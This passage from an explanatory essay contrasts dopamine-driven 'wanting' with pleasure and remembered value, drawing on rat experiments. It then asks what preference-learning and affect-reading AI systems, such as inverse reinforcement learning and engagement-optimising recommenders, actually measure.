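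Normally the neurons responded most to the tone. Amphetamine increased their response to the click relative to the tone, and so did a course of amphetamine that had ended weeks earlier. The two together had a larger effect. The change appeared on the first trials, before the rats could have learned anything new, and the response to the sugar didn't grow.

Berridge and Aldridge conclude that dopamine raises decision utility without raising predicted utility, though they call the evidence "not quite a final proof". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence depends on assuming that the tone carries most of the prediction and the click most of the "wanting". A sceptic could reply that the click also predicts that sugar is one second away, and that amphetamine strengthened this prediction.

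### Rats that rushed towards a disgusting taste

A cleaner way to separate "wanting" from past experience is to find an animal that pursues something it has only ever found disgusting. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this with salt. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.)

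Researchers trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. One lever came with its own sound and signalled that a tube would deliver very salty water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The liquid came whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

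After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it were dangerously short of salt. None of the rats had been in this state before. The next day, the levers came out again but no liquid followed, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. One rat went to the spot before the lever had come out. The sugar lever was as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't just made them more excitable.

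Later that day the experimenters gave the rats the salty water again. The rats' positive facial reactions to it were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the salty water in between.

These rats pursued something they could only remember as disgusting, so "wanting" doesn't have to follow remembered utility. But the experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because the rats did like the salt when they got it. Zhang and colleagues concede this about an earlier version of the experiment.

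The rats may not have been irrational by Berridge's definition either. Over 80% of them made positive facial reactions to the lever before any salt arrived. If those reactions mean that the rats expected a pleasant taste, their predicted utility had risen along with their "wanting", and the prediction was correct. The result also fits Rolls's theory of a single reward value. He already says in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that bodily states such as hunger change the reward value of both a food and the cues for it.

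Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats were less active than normal when the rats tasted salt, but responded strongly to it when the rats were short of sodium. According to the paper, no other food is known to switch between punishment and reward depending on the state of the body.

Berridge (2023), in *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, argues that animals can even desire outcomes they both remember and predict to be bad. The best candidates are the rats that kept returning to the shock rod after amygdala stimulation. The salt rats' bodies had changed in a way that made salt good for them, but nothing comparable had made an electric shock good for the shock-rod rats, and each touch gave them new evidence that the rod hurt. The shock-rod rats are therefore much better evidence than the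 salt rats that decision utility can exceed predicted utility, provided that the stimulation didn't also make the shock feel better or make the rats expect that it would.

### A formula for sudden wanting

Standard models of learning can't explain the salt rats' behaviour on the first trial. In these models, a cue has a stored value that changes a little each time the cue and its outcome occur together. The salt lever's stored value was negative, and it could rise only after the rat had tasted salt in its new state.

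Zhang and colleagues keep the stored value but add a factor, κ (kappa), for the state of the body. It takes effect when the cue appears. When κ is 1, the body is in the same state as during learning, and the cue has its learned value. Hunger, salt shortage or a sensitized dopamine system pushes κ above 1, and a full stomach pushes it below 1. It is never negative. If $V$ is the learned value, the model has two forms:

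$$\text{multiplying: } \kappa V \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } V + \log \kappa$$

In their simulations, a disgusting taste has a learned value of −1.3, and κ goes as high as 5. Using natural logarithms, the two forms give these values for its cue:

| κ | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same state as in training) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −5.2 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues use the additive form for salt because adding can turn a negative value into a positive one, which happens here once κ passes about 3.7. With multiplication, a strong need for salt would make the salt lever more repulsive, because multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. They use multiplication where something good becomes better or worse, as when hunger makes a food cue more attractive or amphetamine strengthens a cue for sugar.

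They considered letting κ be negative so that multiplication could reverse a reward's sign, but this would also reverse the order of similar rewards. Take three tastes worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the worst taste becomes the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which makes all three attractive and keeps their order.

The full model also explains why amphetamine affected the click more than the tone in Tindell's recordings. In the multiplicative form, the pull of a cue at time $t$ is

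$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = \kappa r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that comes with the cue, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of whatever follows, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The factor κ applies only to the immediate reward. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Without the drug, the click has a pull of 1 and the tone 0.9. If amphetamine raises κ to 3, the click's pull rises to 3. The tone stays at 0.9, because no sugar comes with it.

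The model describes these results better than it predicts them, because it doesn't specify in advance whether κ will add or multiply. Zhang and colleagues choose the form according to whether the value changes sign. Each appetite also needs its own κ, because with a single shared κ, a shortage of salt would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. Zhang and colleagues list how κ attaches to the right cue as an unsolved problem.

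Later models are meant to derive the change from what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a simulated learner that tracks how far its body is from balance. Salt is rewarding if it brings the body closer to balance and unpleasant if it moves the body further away, so the same mouthful can be good or bad without a separate rule for switching between the two. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also describes a model in which the value of salt depends on the state of the body.

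### Why other rats had to taste first

The salt result seems to conflict with a well-established finding by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar water, then made them ill after they drank it. The rats kept pressing as if they had no aversion to it, unless the experimenters first let them taste it again. Rats that had tasted it again and found it disgusting made little effort to get more.

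Thirst gave a similar result. Hungry rats learned that a lever brought sugar water and a chain brought food pellets. When the same rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they favored the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns what a reward is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. The salt rats, by contrast, rushed to the lever even though they had never tasted strong salt when they needed it.

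Mike Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the cue. They think a lever that has repeatedly appeared just before salt can itself become attractive when the body needs salt. A rat deciding whether to press for sugar relies more on its memory of how good the sugar was, which doesn't change until it tastes the sugar again.

The experiments also differed in timing. The salty water arrived the instant the lever slid back into the wall, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap to get food. Balleine noticed that rats that had learned the task while hungry, and were now full, still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap.

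These findings could be reconciled if a rat's brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well a plan will turn out, which can cover many steps but changes only with experience. The other is a prediction of what will happen to the body in the next few seconds, such as a salty taste. Inborn circuits could respond to this short-term prediction according to what the body needs now, so a rat short of salt would be drawn to a sign that salt is coming without having to learn that salt is good. Pressing a lever that leads to food several steps later would depend on the general estimate.

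Dickinson once had an experience that fits this account. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off happily to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

The explanation remains unproven. The flap may have smelled of food, although later experiments designed to test the effect of distance also found that tasting mattered more for actions further from the reward. The salt rats might also have once been slightly short of salt and enjoyed slightly salty food. Dickinson and Balleine suspected this kind of carry-over in their own work, where rats didn't need to learn about very dilute sugar water, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty.

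If the explanation is right, a reward may not have a single decision utility, even for one animal at one time. Balleine's full rats would appear to value the food highly if we counted their lever presses, but not if we counted their flap openings.

### Pursuing something without seeing it as good

The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses the tasting experiments to argue that "wanting" is a kind of goal. In the unpublished draft *Liking versus Wanting*, which overlaps with an earlier chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge, he gives the example of playing solitaire as a break from writing. He decides that this round will be the last, loses, and finds himself playing another. He isn't enjoying it, doesn't expect to enjoy winning, and doesn't mind going back to work.

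Carruthers thinks people can acquire a goal like this in two ways. They can imagine their options, notice how each one feels and choose the one that seems best. Or a cue can set the goal directly, because something similar was rewarding in the past. In the second case, a person need not see anything good about the outcome at the time.

This would explain why people with addictions can make elaborate plans to get a drug they expect no pleasure from. Habit explains this less well, because a person who usually injects a drug will snort it if that is the only way to take it. Breaking off a habit is also rarely upsetting, whereas people with addictions can become very distressed when they can't get the drug. On Carruthers's view, they are distressed because something is blocking their goal, and they would be distressed even if they expected no pleasure from achieving it.

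As evidence that a cue can set a goal directly, he cites rats that kept working for food that would now disgust them. He argues that if they had imagined eating it, they would have felt disgust and stopped, as people do when they think of a food that recently made them ill. Dickinson's search for watermelon is a counterexample, because he could think about the fruit and still want it. The rats might also have imagined the food, found it appealing, and wrongly predicted that they would like it.

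Carruthers's claim that these goals are the same thing as incentive salience also has a problem. The rats in the tasting experiments acted on an old value that didn't change with the state of their bodies, whereas Mike Robinson and Berridge's rats responded to their new state immediately, and Berridge regards this sensitivity as a defining feature of "wanting". Carruthers may well be right that people can pursue a goal without seeing anything good in it, but the solitaire player and the rat at the salt lever could be examples of two different processes.

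## What does an AI that learns from behaviour track?

A program given only the moves of Carruthers's solitaire player would treat every new round as evidence that he wanted to play. It would get his decision utility right but have no sign that he had stopped enjoying himself. Inverse reinforcement learning is the most explicit method for learning about people from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse method starts with someone's behaviour and searches for the reward that would best explain it. Engineers often prefer this to having a machine copy the person, because a machine that has learned the goal may achieve it better than the person did, or in situations nobody has demonstrated.

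### From choices to rewards

People don't always choose what they value most, so the program needs an assumption about how often they slip. The usual one is that the probability of choosing an option $a$ rises exponentially with its value $Q(a)$:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

The sum is over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option.

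The program works backwards from the choices. Suppose β is 1 and Anna orders dessert on 73 evenings out of 100 and cheese on the other 27. The formula implies that dessert is worth ln(73/27), or about 1, more than cheese. The two could be worth 1 and 0 or 6 and 5, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking is the same.

The result is decision utility because the calculation uses only choices. If Anna orders dessert because she misremembers the last one, the result is still 1. In the cold-water experiment, 22 students chose the longer trial and 10 chose the shorter, so the program would assign the longer trial a value about 0.8 higher.

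Cue-driven "wanting" affects the inferred reward in the same way. Suppose Anna orders dessert rather than cheese 73% of the time when the trolley passes her table and 27% of the time when it doesn't. A program that records whether the trolley passes will infer that dessert is worth 1 more than cheese when it does and 1 less when it doesn't. If the program assumes that cheese is always worth 3, it will value dessert at 4 with the trolley and 2 without. A robot waiter that maximised this reward would park the trolley beside her and serve dessert, even if she enjoys cheese more.

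Something similar can already happen with advertising. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products.

Under the exponential rule, all errors are random, and serious ones are rarer than minor ones. But many human errors are systematic, and repetition makes them look like preferences. If Anna makes the same mistake every week, the program assigns a higher and higher probability to her liking what she orders.

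### Values and errors

A more ambitious program might try to learn Anna's values and her errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which scores outcomes, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the combination, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. If Anna always orders dessert, both of these fit:

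- Anna values dessert more than cheese and orders what she values most.
- Anna values cheese more than dessert and orders what she values least.

Her behaviour is also consistent with valuing nothing and ordering dessert by reflex. More data won't settle which explanation is true, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. The difference doesn't matter for predicting her next order, but it matters to a waiter who wants to please her, since he should bring dessert if the first line is true and cheese if the second is.

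It doesn't help to prefer the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, because "pick the highest" is no simpler than "pick the lowest". Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account of a person is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This second argument is weaker, because any account that reproduces a person's whole behaviour will be long, and the sensible one might still be the shortest. Even then, its mirror image, with the values and the planner both reversed, would be about equally short.

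People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a program needs some too, because it can't derive them from observation.

Looking inside the person may help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win. If she is calculating the odds from the cards, she expects to win and so wants the money, but if she is judging by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose and so wants to flatter him. An observer who could read her reasoning like a computer program could tell which motive she has, but only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents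 her estimate of that chance. Tindell's recordings from rats' brains depend on a similar assumption about what the neurons' responses represent.

### Learning how people err

In practice, modest assumptions about error can rule out many explanations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated decision-makers with five types of bias and compared ways of inferring their rewards. Programs that learned how the decision-maker erred did better overall than programs that assumed either perfect choices or the exponential rule. Assuming perfect choices worked badly when the choices contained any noise, as did assuming noise when there was none.

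An observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from the resulting error than from a perfect choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who doesn't know that this person is an optimist may conclude that they don't mind falling into the hole.

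In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each one. They therefore don't need to model errors in the behaviour. On a set of robotics tasks, the program inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method works only if new behaviour resembles the training examples.

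The designers of a robotics task can write down its reward, but someone would have to supply Anna's reward. The program would learn to estimate experienced utility if they used her ratings during meals, or remembered utility if they used her ratings from the next day. It could then work from behaviour alone, but only because someone had already taken measurements or asked her.

### A model of scrolling

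*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that aims to make its users happy but can see only how much they consume. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

A user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two decision-makers share control. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. System 1 reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't interested.

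Kleinberg and colleagues use the two systems as a modelling device, an idea they take mainly from economic theories of impatience and divided selves. System 1 is not Berridge's dopamine system. It could represent "wanting", but also habit or short-sightedness.

The model uses four quantities:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
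- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. The user consumes one item and then, with probability $q$, returns to the starting position. The expected length $L$ therefore satisfies $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Each item brings a net gain of $v - W$.

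In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may carry on. With probability $p$ the user consumes another item and then faces the same chance again, so the expected length $M$ satisfies $M = p(1 + M)$, which gives $M = p/(1-p)$. These items have no value to system 2, and each costs $W$ in lost time. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

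If the utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W$ is 1 and $v$ is 2, and compare two kinds of content:

| | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 0.9, $p$ = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| $q$ = 0.8, $p$ = 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Both users' sessions are equally long on average, but one user benefits greatly from visiting and the other doesn't benefit.

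A platform that recorded the length of every session could do slightly better. In this model, session lengths vary more for the first kind of content, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 items compared with 7.1. But even with perfect data on session lengths, the platform couldn't determine which number is $p$ and which is $q$. Swapping them in the second row, so that $q$ is 5/6 and $p$ is 0.8, raises utility from 0 to 2 without changing the probability of any session length.

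"Utility" here means value as system 2 judges it, which may include being well informed or keeping up with friends. It differs from experienced utility. A user might quite enjoy the five extra videos, but that enjoyment has no weight in the model.

### Why maximising engagement can leave users with nothing

Suppose the platform keeps $q$ at 0.8 and makes its content steadily more moreish:

| $p$ | Session length | Utility |
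|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Each extra item lengthens the session by one and lowers the user's utility by one unit. The user keeps visiting as long as total utility isn't negative, so sessions are longest when it reaches zero. If the platform tests each change by comparing session lengths, every step up to that point will look like an improvement. After one more step, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and observe that people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users.

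Utility stops falling at zero only because system 2 predicts it correctly. Someone who overestimates how good the next session will be could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off. Duration neglect might cause this overestimate, if people remember the funniest video of the evening and forget how long they spent on the rest.

Moreish content can be good for users, since content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + $p$ instead of always 2. Utility then rises from 5 at $p$ = 0 to about 6.5 at $p$ = 0.55, before falling to zero at about $p$ = 0.9. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher utility until $p$ reaches about 0.55, and lower utility after that.

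Session length can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. A short repair video might have $v$ = 3 and $q$ = 0.8, which gives a length of 5 and a utility of 10. A rambling series on the same repair with $v$ = 1.5 and $q$ = 0.9 would have double the length and half the utility. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a nearly ideal guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can't check either condition by measuring session length.

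### Decisions made away from the app

Decisions to open or delete an app can provide some of the missing evidence, because system 2 has more control over them than over the next scroll. Suppose users differ in how good their alternatives are, with $W$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Everyone would visit for the first kind of content in the earlier comparison, because it is worthwhile whenever $W$ is below 2. Only half would visit for the second kind, which is worthwhile only when $W$ is below 1. Those who came would still average ten items per session, so long sessions combined with few visitors are a warning sign.

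Some visits are better evidence than others. A notification is a cue, so opening an app in response to one may be little better as evidence than another scroll. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos that friends share on other sites, which reach users before they have decided to visit. If the pull of a phone's cues fades as quickly as the pull of cues did in Wyvell's rats, deciding to delete an app over a quiet breakfast should involve much less "wanting" than deciding to watch one more video at midnight.

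Choices made away from the cue can still reflect mistakes of memory or prediction. They reveal something closer to predicted utility, combined with whatever else the person cares about. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe one of their own first DVD rentals, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*. The renter returned it unwatched after four months and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight. The order was free of temptation but a poor guide to what the renter would watch on an ordinary evening.

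Commitment devices are tools people use to restrict their own later choices. A user who sets a daily limit or adds break reminders to a feed has indicated that they expect to use it more than they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people add reminders as the platform increases engagement. If they do, the extra engagement is probably lowering their utility. The absence of a reminder shows much less. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Take a Break*, note that most platforms offer such prompts but leave users to set them up.

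The platform can also impose a break on everyone and see who leaves. In the model, a break gives system 2 a chance to take over. For the second kind of content, system 2 doesn't want half of the items people consume, so a break just before a randomly chosen item would end the session about half the time. For the first kind, a break would never end the session. Real users may also leave because the interruption annoys them or reminds them of a chore, so the test would work best as a comparison between types of content. Autoplay allows the reverse test. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

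### Return visits and ratings

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose choosing content by whether it brings people back instead of by what they click. They assume that each session makes future visits more likely in two ways. Impulsive appeal has a strong effect that fades quickly, and useful content has an effect that lasts. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

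$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right],$$

where μ is the user's basic rate and the sum covers all past visits, at times $t'$. The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are how many further visits a session triggers through impulse and through usefulness, and both depend on what the user saw. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are how fast the two effects fade, with $\beta_1$ larger. If they are 2 and 0.1 per day, only 0.2% of the impulsive effect remains after three days, compared with 74% of the useful one. Someone who comes back on the third day probably does so because the last visit was worthwhile.

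Agarwal and colleagues prove that a program can separate the two effects under fairly mild conditions, and show that the method works on artificial data. Its weak point is the assumption that only usefulness has a lasting effect. A single surge of "wanting" may be brief, but if Robinson and Berridge are right, surges can keep recurring in a sensitized person. A compulsive gambler reliably returns to a betting site, and the method could wrongly count this as evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction.

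Anwar and colleagues combine choices with ratings. They give each item an enrichment $e$, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation $m$, which is its immediate pull. Users choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two, so clicks alone can't separate enrichment from temptation. Ratings are also a weighted average, but Anwar and colleagues assume people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose.

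Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, and a film scores 5 on the first measure and 3 on the second:

$$0.25e + 0.75m = 5, \qquad 0.75e + 0.25m = 3$$

The solution is $e$ = 2 and $m$ = 6, so the film is very tempting and not very enriching. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the same scores would give $e$ = 3 and $m$ of about 5.7. The answer depends on the weights, which the program also has to estimate.

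Even if a recommender knows which item would enrich a user most, recommending it can fail because the user may ignore it. For someone who would otherwise gamble online, Anwar and colleagues would suggest an entertaining popular science show over a more enriching lecture. In simulations with 1,000 users, a recommender that took this into account gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on real film ratings, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings, so the test can't show whether the method correctly separates enrichment from temptation in real people. The method also needs users to provide ratings, so it doesn't learn from behaviour alone.

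### What it costs users to steer

Users could also try to correct the algorithm by refusing content they find tempting but not very worthwhile. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. Suppose Anna is working and wants calm music, which she values at 10 per session. She also likes a singer whose songs distract her, and she values them at 8 per session while she works. The singer holds her attention for longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement would play the singer's songs instead.

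In the hardest case, other listeners' behaviour has made the singer the default, and Anna can show that she is different only by refusing the singer. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next step compared with the present one. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets 8/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once and gets calm music from then on, she gets nothing now and 10γ/(1 − γ) later. Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8.

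Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead a person takes into account. If the better content is worth $r_b$ and the tempting content $r_a$, users will steer the algorithm only if their horizon is longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

For Anna this is 10/2, or 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9 to her, it would be 10 steps. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the algorithm shows them, so it doesn't learn to show them anything else.

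A button for showing disinterest can make steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Anna can press it and still listen to the singer some of the time, so she gives up less while the algorithm learns what she wants. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali's theorem is about an idealised user who knows what each kind of content is worth and has full control over whether to start listening. A strong cue could weaken that control, and then even a far-sighted user might fail to refuse. Users who steer the algorithm may also refuse content they enjoy. Shirali assumes that the algorithm understands these strategies, but a program using the ordinary exponential rule would conclude from Anna's refusals that she dislikes a singer she enjoys.

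## What does an AI that reads affect track?

A program that could see the solitaire player's face would see that he looks bored, which his moves don't show. Researchers have begun to build systems that learn from feelings or brain activity instead of choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a robot that gets part of its reward from a person's brain signals, recorded while the robot moves. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a language model to improve the mood of a simulated user.

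Suppose a system of this sort could read feelings perfectly. At any moment it would know the person's instant utility, but it still wouldn't know what the feeling was about. People feel good because of things that are happening, and also because of things they are looking forward to or remembering. What a reading reveals about an outcome therefore depends on when the program takes it:

| When the program takes the reading | Anna and the dessert | What the reading reflects |
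|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | She looks excited when the trolley appears | A mixture of "wanting", predicted utility and the pleasure of anticipation |
| During it | She smiles as she eats | Something close to instant utility |
| After it | She smiles as she tells a friend about it | Remembered utility |

### Looking forward

Anna may be excited because she feels a pull towards the dessert, because she expects it to taste good, or because she enjoys looking forward to it. The economist George Loewenstein argued that anticipation is a pleasure with a value of its own. This would explain why some people save cake for tomorrow, although standard theory implies they should eat it now.

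In *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) tested how people value anticipation. On each trial, 39 men learned their chance of seeing a picture of an attractive woman, from 5% to 95%, and how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 40 seconds. They then chose between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". Their choice didn't affect the wait or the chance of seeing the picture, so someone who cared only about the picture would have no reason to prefer either option. The men tended to prefer finding out, especially when the wait was longer.

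Anticipation alone doesn't explain this. Suppose the chance is 50%, and looking forward to a certain picture for 40 seconds is worth 10. A man who keeps the result secret gets half of that, or 5. A man who finds out gets 10 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages 5. Iigaya and colleagues therefore propose that surprising news strengthens anticipation for the rest of the wait. If good news raises its value from 10 to 15, finding out is worth 7.5 on average, an advantage of 2.5. If the wait is so short that anticipation is worth only 2, the same proportional boost gives an advantage of just 0.5. (The full model also includes the disappointment of bad news.)

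Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, followed the model's value of anticipation during the wait but didn't significantly follow the ordinary expected value of the picture. These two values usually rise together as a reward approaches, so they are easy to confuse.

Iigaya and colleagues estimated the "value of anticipation" from choices, so strictly speaking it is part of the decision utility of finding out, though the name suggests a pleasure. Their evidence that the men enjoyed the wait is informal and comes from the men's comments, which largely fitted the idea that good news made them more excited.

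Facial reactions before a reward are also hard to interpret. In the experiment with chocolate milk and gentle strokes, Korb and colleagues recorded people's faces for three seconds after announcing which reward was on offer. People's frowning muscle relaxed more when they said they wanted the reward more, and when they then squeezed harder to get it. Their smiling muscle also became more active with greater wanting, but only for the milk. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* reports a similar experiment that used only touch. Smiling increased with wanting once people knew which touch they would get, but not while they knew only which one they could try for.

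Facial expressions before food could reflect wanting or expected enjoyment, since people who say they want chocolate milk probably also expect to enjoy it. Blocking either dopamine or opioids made Korb's volunteers frown more before food, as one would expect if the expression has several sources. A program that used excitement beforehand to measure how good something is would overrate whatever has the strongest cues or the most enjoyable build-up.

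### While it is happening

Expressions during a reward are better evidence of how it feels. Korb's placebo group smiled more at rewards they liked more. People's frowning muscles also relaxed more in the five seconds after milk they had liked more, though this wasn't clear for touch.

Even a perfect reading of instant utility applies to the whole situation, not just to the food. A driver may enjoy a sports car while thinking about it but stop noticing the pleasure while talking to a passenger. In *Attentional Modulation of Brain Responses to Primary Appetitive and Aversive Stimuli* (2015), Field, Buck and colleagues, including Kahneman, looked for this effect in the brain. They scanned the brains of 17 people while squirting small amounts of fruit juice or bitter quinine into their mouths through a modified pacifier. Meanwhile, the participants watched a series of letters and said whether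 each one matched a fixed target (the easy task) or the letter three places earlier (the hard task).

The striatum responded less to both liquids during the hard task. The visual cortex's response to a flickering checkerboard didn't change significantly, so the hard task hadn't weakened responses throughout the brain.

This suggests that distraction can weaken pleasure, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated the liquids only after the scan, so we don't know whether the juice felt less pleasant during the hard task. The scans also showed little difference between the responses to juice and quinine, although people rated the juice at about +3.2 and the quinine at about −3.2 on a scale from −5 to +5. A program that relied on this signal from the striatum could classify an unpleasant taste as pleasant.

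If attention does change pleasure, reading affect has an advantage over asking, because the question "How much are you enjoying this?" makes people attend to their enjoyment and may increase it. A program that read Anna's face without interrupting her would record how much she enjoyed her dinner while an argument about house prices distracted her. But it would be wrong to conclude from a low reading that she doesn't much like the food.

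### Looking back

*What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) compared predicted, instant and remembered utility for the same holidays. Before leaving, 41 students predicted how much they would enjoy their spring break. During trips that lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt. They rated the holiday from memory a few days after returning and again about four weeks after returning. About a week after that, they said whether they would take the same trip again.

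The students predicted and remembered more enjoyment, and also more unpleasant emotions, than they had reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the many uneventful moments in a holiday, which would make it seem both better and worse than it was. Students who had expected more also tended to remember more, even after the analysis accounted for how they had felt while away.

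When the analysis included all three measures, only remembered utility predicted whether students wanted to repeat the trip. The students weren't making a real choice, and the study used ratings rather than facial expressions. Still, the result shows why a happy face afterwards is poor evidence of how a holiday felt. Someone who smiles while describing a trip is responding to a memory, which partly reflects what they had hoped for. A program trained on those smiles might predict the next booking well but misjudge how much the person enjoyed the trip.

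### Three evenings

Suppose a program scores a person's pleasure every ten minutes while they scroll through a feed. On evening A they scroll for an hour. On evening B they start the same way but stop after three scores, and on evening C they stop after one.

| Evening | Scores | Length | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, +4, +1, −1, −1, −2 | 60 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| B | +6, +4, +1 | 30 minutes | 11 | 3.5 |
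| C | +6 | 10 minutes | 6 | 6 |

Session length ranks A first, the sum ranks B first, and the peak-end rule ranks C first. The average score also ranks C first, at 6, compared with about 3.7 for B and 1.2 for A. A program could read every moment correctly and still recommend any of the three evenings, depending on how it combined the readings.

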